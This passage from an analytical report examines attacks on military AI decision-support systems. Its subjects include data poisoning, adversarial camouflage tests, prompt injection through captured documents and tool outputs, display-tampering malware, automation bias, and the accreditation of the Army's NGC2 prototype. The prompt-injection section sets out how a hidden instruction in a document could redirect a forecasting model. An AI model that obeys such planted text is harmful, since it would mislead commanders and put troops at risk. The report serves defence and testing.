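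False material can also reach a model that has finished training. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes chatbots that recommended a non-existent fitness tracker within hours, some of which still did so a day after the fraud became public. The speed suggests that the chatbots were looking the product up, since retraining takes much longer. Sellers on Chinese shopping sites offer tools for this kind of manipulation for about $520 to $4,765 for three months. A brigade's assistant that searches the web for river levels or local news would be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

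These examples come from civilian systems, and a brigade's own drone video is much harder to reach than a lapsed website. But Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, considers American forces particularly vulnerable because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' training data and expect them to do the same.

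As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance advises that slow changes in a model's inputs or performance are probably drift, the natural ageing of a model as the world changes, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. Conti recommends small distortions that build up over time, which would look like drift under this rule. Suppose someone shifts the recorded positions of enemy units by 50 metres a day, and the software raises an alarm only when the average position error changes by 500 metres in a day. After 60 days the records are three kilometres off and no alarm has sounded. The brigade therefore also needs to compare today's data with a trusted copy from months ago.

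Cleaning one database may not be enough. Military and civilian organisations mix, reuse and share datasets, so poisoned data rarely stays in one system, according to the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*.

### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks, which use small, calculated changes to an input to make a model misclassify it. A well-known example is a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern made a vision model label it a rifle. In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND tested how well such attacks would hide military equipment. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the attacks pose less risk to US forces than the academic research implies.

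In the main experiment, the team drove a Jeep through high desert and woodland while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns, called patches, to the Jeep that were designed to confuse three detection models. They assumed the best case for the attacker, who knew everything about the models. When the team added the patches digitally to test images, detection rates fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against a sensor at a realistic distance.

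They also calculated that if a patch worked on 99% of video frames, at 30 frames per second the model would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which favors the defender. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

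Simpler tricks worked at least as well on other sensors. In a simulation of radar images, placing a metal reflector one foot wide on top of each vehicle reduced a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised the score back to 56. For intercepted speech, a model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. Cutting the sampling rate by only 10%, which a human listener would not notice, significantly reduced accuracy.

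Keeping the model secret helped only a little in a test with small pictures of animals and vehicles. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. The team cautions that the model was simple and that results will vary.

The RAND results do not contradict Bresnick and Probasco, because the two works cover different attacks. Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied physical attempts to hide an object from a sensor. They left out decoys, such as the wooden vehicles on the road to A, and attacks on stored or transmitted data, which require access to the defender's network. Bresnick and Probasco focus on the data. A brigade can reasonably worry less about patterned camouflage and more about decoys, static and false records. The RAND experiments are also four years old and did not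 include language models, which an enemy can mislead with ordinary sentences.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. It works because a language model receives its real instructions and the material as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to treat them differently, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that it will.

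Suppose a brigade's system summarises captured documents before it makes a forecast. One document contains an instruction in tiny type for any AI system to treat reports about bridge A as a deception. If the model follows the instruction, it discounts the drone images and forecasts a crossing at bridge B. The computer then signs the forecast as usual.

Connecting the model to tools gives the enemy more ways to deliver a malicious instruction and lets that instruction do more damage. The instruction could arrive in an email, a web page or a weather service's reply. If the model can also write to the brigade's database, a single successful instruction could leave a false record that affects later forecasts even after someone deletes the original document.

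*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave this way. The organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, covering 41 kinds of misbehaviour by agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. They kept at most nine for each combination of model and behaviour, and for some combinations nobody succeeded. The collection shows that successful attacks are plentiful and varied, but it leaves out the failures, so it doesn't give a success rate. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, says that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk that an attacker who can supply input will trigger misbehaviour.

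A brigade can still limit the effect of a hidden instruction. One model, with no access to tools or other files, reads each outside document and fills in a short form with the place, time, type of vehicle and number seen. Ordinary software checks that each entry is of the right kind, and the forecasting model sees only the form. A hidden instruction can still make the first model enter a false number, but the forecasting model no longer receives instructions about what to conclude. The brigade then has one false report among many, a problem that intelligence staff already know how to handle. The brigade also loses any detail that doesn't fit the form.

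Another test is to repeat the forecast with one document missing each time. If removing a captured letter moves the forecast from B back to A, an analyst should read that letter. With 20 documents and ten seconds per forecast, this takes a little over three minutes. An enemy who plants the same instruction in two documents would defeat the test, because one copy remains when the other is removed. Leaving out every pair of documents takes 190 forecasts and about 32 minutes, which is fast enough for a crossing expected in three hours but not for a missile warning.

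### A screen that shows the wrong bridge

The software that checks a signature and the software that displays text on the screen are usually different programs. Malware that controls only the display program can show "B" beside a green tick after a genuine forecast for A passes every check. The log will contain the correct forecast, so an investigator who reads only the log will find nothing wrong. Stuxnet similarly showed the operators at Natanz false readings on screens that otherwise worked normally.

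A short check code on the same screen does not help, because the malware can display the right code next to the wrong bridge. The officer needs a second way to see the message, such as a small handheld device that receives the same signed forecast, verifies it and shows only the bridge, the likelihood and the time. The handheld should run different software and have no connection to the main terminal, so that the malware would have to infect both devices and make the same change on each.

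If the brigade has no such device, the officer can read the forecast back to the headquarters by field telephone or voice radio, and the person at the other end can compare it with the original on a separate terminal. A read-back takes about ten seconds, a short delay for a forecast used to decide where the reserve goes. Reading back all 300 predictions a day would take 50 minutes and give enemy direction finders many more transmissions, so the brigade should use read-backs only for predictions at integrity level 3.

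The same malware can also alter outgoing orders. An officer who approves a strike on one set of coordinates may unknowingly send another, so the gun crew should read the coordinates back too.

### Why the truth may arrive too late

A false forecast of a crossing at 0500 is exposed by morning, but many predictions can't be checked so quickly. An army that strikes a distant building its system has labelled a depot may wait months before it can reach the site and check. Kallberg (2020), in *For ethical artificial intelligence, security is pivotal*, warns that in a large conflict, evidence that invalidates AI-supported decisions may take weeks to reach the operators or surface only after the war. Operators who would soon notice that they keep missing a visible target may not notice that the system is sending them after worthless ones, and each strike can reveal the position of the unit that fires.

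A commander's response to a forecast can also remove the evidence of whether it was false. If the reserve moves to A and nobody crosses, the forecast may have been false, or the enemy may have seen the reserve and called off the attack.

Even when the brigade learns outcomes, it needs many of them to detect a moderate loss of accuracy. If tampering lowers the share of correct forecasts from 70% to 60%, the brigade needs about 136 forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At two outcomes a day, collecting them takes almost ten weeks.

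### Experiments on trusting machine advice

A person who sees the forecast before it goes out might catch the error sooner, but experiments show that people easily accept a machine's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, but participants were told that the gauges were always accurate. When the computer failed to mention a problem, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it in about 65% of cases.

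In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark, decided whether it showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire a drone's missile. After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to 50%.

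Holbrook's participants were not trained soldiers, and brief, confusing pictures leave people unsure of their own memory. An officer who knows the river may be harder to persuade. But an officer judging a forecast of enemy intent is also uncertain and cannot look up the answer. The participants had committed to a judgement before they heard the robot's, so asking staff to write down their own estimate first may not be enough. It would be safer for a second officer to make an estimate without seeing the forecast and send it directly to the commander.

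Explanations from the system can make a false prediction harder to catch. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which explanations made users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. A language model can also generate reasons that fit what the user expects but have little to do with how it reached its answer. The paper suggests that the system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of stating a 90% chance of an uprising. An officer can then ask whether those cases resemble the present one.

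A good record may also make people less watchful. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, relays an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users pay closer attention to a system that often fails. An enemy who falsifies one forecast after months of accurate ones benefits from the trust that those forecasts built.

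### How much a disagreement proves

The brigade needs an independent source to check predictions against, because neither signatures nor instinct will reliably expose a false one. Suppose someone has falsified 1% of predictions, and the source disagrees with 90% of the falsified ones. It also disagrees with 20% of the genuine ones, because both the source and the system are sometimes wrong.

Each disagreement is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the prediction is falsified. By Bayes' rule, the odds of falsification start at 1 to 99 and are multiplied by 4.5 for each independent source that disagrees:

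odds after n disagreements = (1 / 99) × 4.5ⁿ

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The table applies this formula to 300 predictions a day, of which 3 are falsified and 297 are genuine.

| Independent sources, all disagreeing | Chance of falsification | Falsified predictions flagged per day | Genuine predictions flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.7 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
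| 3 | 48% | 2.2 | 2.4 |

One disagreement is therefore a reason to ask a second source rather than reject the forecast. An officer who raised a full alarm at every disagreement would raise about 62 a day, 59 of them false. Waiting for three disagreements reduces the alarms to between four and five a day but misses about a quarter of the falsified predictions.

A source agrees with 10% of falsified predictions and 80% of genuine ones, so each agreement divides the odds of falsification by eight. If three sources disagree and a fourth agrees, the fourth lowers the chance of falsification from 48% to about 10%.

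The starting estimate matters as much as the sources. If the brigade has just lost a terminal to the enemy and thinks 10% of predictions may be false, one disagreement raises the chance that a prediction is false to 33%, and two raise it to 69%.

All these results assume that the reports are independent. If three reports rely on the same patrol, they count as one disagreement, and the chance of falsification is still 4%. An enemy can also falsify both the forecast and the source used to check it, so that they agree. A second language model that reads the same reports is therefore a poor check. A good check uses a different kind of sensor, reaches the headquarters by a different route and has different people in charge. For the bridge forecast, a patrol could walk to the road and touch one of the vehicles.

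Counting sources is especially unsafe with material from the internet. The NSA guidance suggests that developers using web data could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, because an attacker would then have to poison them all. But CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* reports that one Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year. An attacker publishing at that scale can make it look as though many sources agree on a false claim.

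A simple majority vote between sensors can fail even when no enemy is interfering. Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. They concluded that two of the car's three kinds of sensor had failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a vote could have overruled the third. The software also changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds, each time discarding the record of the pedestrian's movement. The team recommends keeping a running model of every object and matching new detections to it, whatever label each sensor gives. The screen in the brigade's headquarters should likewise show when one sensor disagrees, not just the majority's answer.

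### Signs that justify an investigation

Most odd results have innocent causes, so staff need a quick check for each.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast reverses without an important new report | Someone updated the model or its settings | Rerun the earlier data on a second computer |
| Two or more independent sources contradict one feed | The sensor is faulty or its clock is wrong | Point a different kind of sensor at the same place |
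| Figures in a feed jump suddenly | A supplier switched from miles to kilometres | Compare the time of the jump with the log of changes |
| The assistant uses a tool the task did not need | The user's request was unclear | Read the documents it opened just before |
| The screen and the read-back differ | The display software has a bug | Compare both with the signed original |

A failed quick check, or two signs at once, should start the full response. The brigade should name an officer on each shift who can order it, because a duty officer who has to wake superiors for permission may leave the false forecast in use until morning.

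Too much suspicion also helps the enemy. Conti counts lost confidence as a benefit of poisoning to the attacker, since an army that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human methods. An enemy might achieve this by planting a few clumsy falsifications for the brigade to find. The brigade should therefore stop using as little as possible, starting with the suspect feed rather than the whole system.

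### Isolating the feed and recalling predictions

Suppose that at 0220 a patrol finds that the vehicles on the road to A are made of wood, and a second drone with a heat camera sees no warm engines. The brigade could respond in this order:

1. The duty officer stops the system from using the first drone's reports but keeps recording them. Cutting the link completely would tell the enemy that the trick had failed and destroy a source of evidence.
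2. The system repeats the 0200 forecast without those reports. If the probability for A falls from 70% to 35%, the forecast depended on them.
3. The software lists every prediction that used the suspect reports, directly or through another prediction. A supply plan that sent fuel towards A may never have touched the video, but it relied on the forecast.
4. The headquarters sends a signed recall that names each withdrawn prediction by its sequence number. Each unit's computer marks those predictions as withdrawn and asks the officer to confirm.
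5. Staff telephone any unit that has not confirmed, and ask every unit what orders it has already given.

Step 3 is possible only if the system recorded the sources of each prediction when it made the prediction. The NSA guidance recommends recording every change to the data in a signed log from which nobody can delete entries. Such a log helps trace where bad data entered.

Forty sequence numbers of eight bytes each fill 320 bytes, so the recall message, with an ML-DSA-87 signature, takes about four seconds to send at 9,600 bits per second. Undoing decisions takes longer. If the reserve left for A at 0210, it may already be halfway there, so the officer should call the reserve's commander before sending the list to everyone else.

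If staff suspect a screen or computer, they should not use it to discuss the investigation, because the enemy may be reading it. A field telephone or a messenger is safer. A suspect computer also needs different handling from a suspect sensor, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of the malware. But leaving it on gives the intruder time to delete files. A reasonable compromise is to disconnect it from the network, copy its memory and then shut it down. If nobody present knows how to copy the memory, the brigade should leave the disconnected machine running under guard and move its work to the spare.

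Investigators will need the original sensor data, the forecast and its signature, the model identifier, the model's input documents, and a photograph of the screen. Staff should copy the files to a device that cannot overwrite them, hash each copy, and send the hashes to another headquarters. If someone later alters a file, its hash will no longer match the one held there. Staff should also record who handled each device and when.

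Other units may have the same problem, so the brigade should report the incident even if it caused no harm. Probasco and colleagues propose that each unit appoint an AI safety officer to document such incidents and share them with developers and other users. According to the RAND team, developers can often protect a model against a specific known attack within hours by updating its software, while training people to change their procedures takes weeks.

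### Continuing by hand

While the system is unavailable or under suspicion, the staff still have to decide where to send the reserve. They can plot reports on a paper map, work out how quickly the enemy can reach each bridge, and make their own estimate.

The decision to switch depends on how accurate that estimate is. Suppose a falsified forecast always sends the reserve to the wrong bridge, a genuine one is right 70% of the time, and f is the chance of falsification. The forecast is then right with probability 0.7 × (1 − f). If the staff's own estimate is right 60% of the time, it is more reliable than the forecast once f exceeds 1 − 0.6 / 0.7, or about 14%. With the figures from the cross-check, the brigade should switch to manual methods after two disagreements, when f is 17%.

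If the staff are out of practice and right only 52% of the time, the threshold rises to about 26%, and they should keep following the forecast until a third source contradicts it. These thresholds are probably too high, because a source that contradicts the forecast is also direct evidence about where the enemy will cross. The staff can use that evidence in their own estimate, but the old forecast was made without it.

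Pfaff warns that relying on AI can erode skills, especially mental ones, which may be hard to regain when people need them. A brigade could switch the system off for one planning exercise a month and compare the staff's estimates with what happened. It would then know how accurate its staff are without the system, instead of guessing 60%.

Staff cannot replace all of the system's predictions by hand. At 20 minutes each, 300 predictions a day would take 100 hours of staff time, more than twelve officers can provide in eight-hour shifts. If 30 of those predictions are at integrity level 3, those 30 would take ten hours. The brigade should decide in advance which of the other 270 it can do without, such as the forecasts of truck repairs, and who will tell the units that depend on them.

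## Testing and approving a system before commanders rely on it

In the US armed forces, an authorising official decides whether a decision support system's protections work well enough before a brigade uses it in battle. In approving the system, the official accepts the remaining security risk on the organisation's behalf. This approval is called an Authorization to Operate, which Carroll (2026) describes in *Outpaced* as the federal government's formal mechanism for assessing and approving software.

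Under Air Force Research Laboratory rules, the official can issue an authorisation to operate, a denial, or an interim authorisation to test, which lets a unit try a system before relying on it. An official can also approve a system with conditions, such as a limit to Secret data or a date by which the supplier must repair a known flaw.

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) governs the approval process. Staff rate the harm a failure could do, choose protections to match, install them and assess them. An official then decides whether to approve the system, and monitoring continues for as long as it runs. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a faster version with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* places the official's decision in the fourth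 phase.

For the bridge forecast, an official should ask for:

- a list of every component with its hash, to show that the brigade will receive the version that the testers examined;
- the access rules as the running system applies them, because a design document shows only what the supplier intended;
- the results of every test, including those that failed before a repair;
- a report from testers who do not work for the supplier and who chose their own attacks;
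- a list of known flaws, with a person and a date for each repair;
- a record of how often past forecasts came true.

### The Next Generation Command and Control prototype

The best public record of such an assessment concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The US Army wants NGC2 to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data on which commanders run applications and AI models. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

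On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for a prototype battlefield communication system, told the Army in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports the main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or task, and the system did not log what users did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be examined. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without being noticed.

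In the brigade with two bridges, a mechanic checking the truck-repair forecast could have opened the intercepted call. Without a log, the brigade could not have found out who, if anyone, had read it. The memo also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

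Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. According to The Sunday Guardian, he added that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had some.

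In these replies, no one denies that the flaws existed in early September. Palantir's answer covers only its own product, whereas the memo covered the whole system, including the other companies' applications. Garciga's account is plausible, because early reviews of prototypes are meant to find flaws. But no follow-up assessment seems to be public, so outsiders must rely on claims by the Army and its suppliers that the repairs worked.

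The Washington Times (2025) reported that a version of the 2026 defence bill would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until lawmakers had proof that the system worked. The Army continued with the programme, and in June 2026 it chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer for all of NGC2, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a parallel system with another Army division, will now help to install Anduril's.

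In July the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a large mock battle in the Mojave Desert. By then the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios's *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Such monitoring provides some of the visibility the memo had found lacking, although it is different from recording which user opened which file.

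The exercise also exposed ordinary problems. Some soldiers lost access to parts of the system when their connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while learning to use their tablets. An earlier version had required troops to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders had the vendors redesign it to need only one login. Some of the hardware worked poorly in the heat, according to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*.

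On 29 July the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). III Armored Corps began receiving the network and computing equipment in September, but not the data and application layers. I Corps was due to get the full system, starting with software in October. That month the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). The commander responsible for fielding the system said the pace now depends on money (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). The Army has asked for $4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year.

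### What US law and presidential policy require

Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act, which Congress passed in December 2025, orders a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025, in AGORA, Georgetown's archive of AI laws). The policy must cover model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft, attacks through suppliers, and model files that run hidden code when loaded. The section also requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, the areas where the NGC2 prototype fell short.

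*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. Contractors must protect the most capable AI about as well as national security systems, the legal category for computers used in military and intelligence work. The Pentagon must also weigh the security gained against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The section sets a deadline for a progress report to Congress but none for the framework itself.

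The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for testing to assure the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause may deter a supplier from changing the model, but a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can still do so. For a level 3 forecast, the brigade should therefore hold the model file.

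NSPM-12, the source of the CNSSP-15 and cross-domain rules covered earlier, followed a week later. It also makes NIST standards the minimum for national security systems unless a government committee decides otherwise. Agencies must keep a yearly inventory of these systems, and the NSA's director may issue emergency orders to protect them. An authorising official can use these rules to reject a system with an unapproved cipher or guard, but the rules set no limit on how often a forecast may carry the wrong label.

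Several deadlines have passed, and few of the resulting documents are in public view.

| Document | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 | No public version known |
| Section 1513 progress report to Congress | 16 June 2026 | No public version known |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | No public version known |
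| NSPM-11 policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | No public version known |
| NSPM-11 strategy with baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 | No public version known |
| NSPM-11 standard test methods for AI | 3 October 2026 | No public version known |
| Department-wide framework for assessing AI models | June 2027 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may still have met its deadlines, because reports to Congress often stay unpublished and NSPM-11 requires White House officials to review the strategy and the test methods before publication. In September, the Pentagon issued rules on a related subject, the use of AI to write software, according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). The last date in the table comes from WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

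An official approving a system today can use the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which adapts the older framework to AI. The guide predates both sections of the act and both memoranda.

### NATO and British rules

NATO requires formal accreditation for any system that handles its classified information. Its 2021 AI strategy sets out principles for responsible use, including reliability and traceability, and calls for testing throughout a system's life. The principles do not set pass marks, so each country has to decide how many failures to accept.

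Britain has moved away from one-off accreditation. Since 2023 the Ministry of Defence has used Secure by Design, which makes the people who own and deliver a programme responsible for its security from first design to disposal. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, adds rules for making AI dependable. Continuous responsibility suits AI because a certificate can go out of date once a supplier retrains the model. The weakness is that the people judging a programme's risks also want it to succeed. Chiulli, by contrast, worked in the chief information officer's office, outside the team building NGC2, which may have made it easier to write such a blunt memo.

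A brigade with British and American units may need to satisfy both countries' approval systems. The two countries can save time by agreeing on one set of tests and letting each country's official judge the same results.

### A test plan for the bridge forecast

The plan below uses the radio, label and logging designs from earlier sections. Its time limits are only examples. The brigade should set its own before the first test, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results.

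| Test | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Altered message | Change one random bit in each of 3,000 encrypted forecasts. Then use a stolen group key to send forecasts with a valid tag and a false signature | No altered forecast reaches the screen, and every false signature alerts the security officer |
| Replayed message | Resend 3,000 recorded forecasts, some after restarting the receiver. Hold back others until they expire | None becomes the current forecast |
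| Mislabelled message | Move labels between forecasts. Run 200 forecasts whose correct labels an officer has already decided | Every moved label fails its signature check, and the software never assigns a label below the officer's |
| Revoked device | Cancel a tablet's access, then use it to request, read and sign forecasts | The server refuses within one minute, and every connected unit has a new key within 30 minutes |
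| Lost link | Cut off a battalion for six hours, then reconnect it | The screen marks the old forecast as expired on time, and the log afterwards has no gaps or duplicates |
| Insider | Give one tester an ordinary Secret account and another an administrator's account | The Secret user opens nothing above Secret, and the administrator cannot sign a forecast or erase the copy of the log at another headquarters |
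| Audit trail | Pick 50 predictions at random and ask an outsider to trace each one. Secretly delete one log entry | The outsider finds the sources, model, label and readers of all 50 within a day, and notices the deletion |

A receiver that rejected everything would pass the first two tests, so the testers must mix in genuine forecasts. They might require the receiver to accept at least 2,990 of 3,000 that arrive intact and on time. Soldiers should operate the system during testing while wearing gloves and riding in moving vehicles, because troops who find a login too slow may leave a tablet unlocked or share an account, which bypasses the access rules.

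The insider test takes little effort and would probably have exposed the NGC2 prototype's worst flaw within minutes. A tester with an ordinary account needed only to try opening a file that the account should not have had access to.

### How much 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the receiver wrongly accepts an altered forecast with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

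(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Sending 3,000 forecasts with ML-DSA-87 signatures at 9,600 bits per second takes about three and a half hours.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. If the same limit applied to labels, a system making 300 predictions a day could mislabel about two a week. To support a limit of one wrong label a year, testers would need about 328,000 trials without an error. A computer can run these over a cable, but someone has to know the correct label for each.

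If one trial in the series fails, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the failure is an accepted forgery, the developers should find the cause, repair it and restart the count. The official should ask how many times the developers have restarted. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Repeating the test 20 times without changing anything important raises the chance of at least one such run to 64%.

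Trials on the same equipment are not fully independent. If one radio in ten has a faulty clock, a test on three radios has a 73% chance of missing the fault, however many messages each receives. A test needs 29 radios to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one.

The greatest limitation of random trials is that an enemy chooses messages deliberately. Suppose a programming mistake makes the receiver skip its tag and signature checks whenever a two-byte length field holds one particular value of the 65,536 possible. If the field varies at random, 3,000 trials have only about a 5% chance of hitting that value, so the system will probably pass. An enemy with a captured tablet can find the value by trying all 65,536 in a laboratory or by reading the program, after which the attack works every time.

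Random trials are good at finding accidental faults, such as a wrong clock or a check that someone forgot to switch on. To test the system against deliberate attacks, the official needs a red team, a group of specialists who play the enemy. They should have the source code, a working tablet and several weeks. Their report cannot give a failure rate, but it should list what they tried and how far they got.

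Testers can roughly estimate how many flaws remain in a system by having two teams search it separately. If one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and 10 of these were found by both, the second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too.

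### Delay and early flaws

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in July 2026 that moving too slowly is a bigger risk to national defence than moving too fast. He thinks the winner will be the side that can find a target, process the data and strike first. Approval can be slow. Carroll cites descriptions of the process as ineffective, duplicative and in need of reform, and calls it a major barrier between the best technology and the troops who need it.

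Delay does harm even in the bridge example. If staff working by hand choose the right bridge 60% of the time and the system chooses it 70% of the time, a brigade that makes one such decision a week chooses the wrong bridge about five more times for each year it waits.

US government policy has moved towards faster adoption of AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The legal site Lawfare reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and has set up a board to remove whatever slows AI down. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 as a shift from putting caution first to putting adoption first.

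One reason for caution is that a flaw becomes more dangerous when many units share the same system. Suppose ten brigades each face a 10% chance that an enemy exploits a flaw in their software during a decisive battle. If each brigade has different software with unrelated flaws, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If all ten share one data layer and one flaw, that chance is 10%. On average one brigade fails in both cases, but only the shared flaw could lose the whole battle at once. An enemy with lasting, unnoticed access could also wait until that battle to use the access.

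One repair to a shared layer can also protect every unit that is still connected. But institutions do not always make repairs promptly. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had put them in "potential peril", according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). A flaw that would take a week to fix in a prototype may last for years once several corps depend on the software around it.

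Congress has tried to speed up approval while preserving testing. The 2026 act sets time limits for officials who approve cloud software and restricts the Pentagon's power to abolish the red teams that test its programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee has drafted provisions for the 2027 act, not yet law, that would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

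NGC2 gives some support to each side. The Army got a working prototype to soldiers quickly and, by its own account, fixed most of the flaws within weeks. But the Army learned how serious the flaws were because an official outside the programme examined the system and recorded them. There is no public evidence that an enemy exploited the flaws, and the system has not yet faced a capable enemy in war, so we cannot tell from its record how much risk the Army took.

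An official can often avoid choosing between full approval and a long delay by limiting the data a system holds. The September 2025 prototype let every user see everything, which does little harm if the system holds only data that every user is allowed to see. A brigade could start with truck-repair forecasts and public weather reports while the developers build access control. It could add the bridge forecast once the system passes the insider and audit tests, and the intercepted call only after a red team has tried to steal data from the system.
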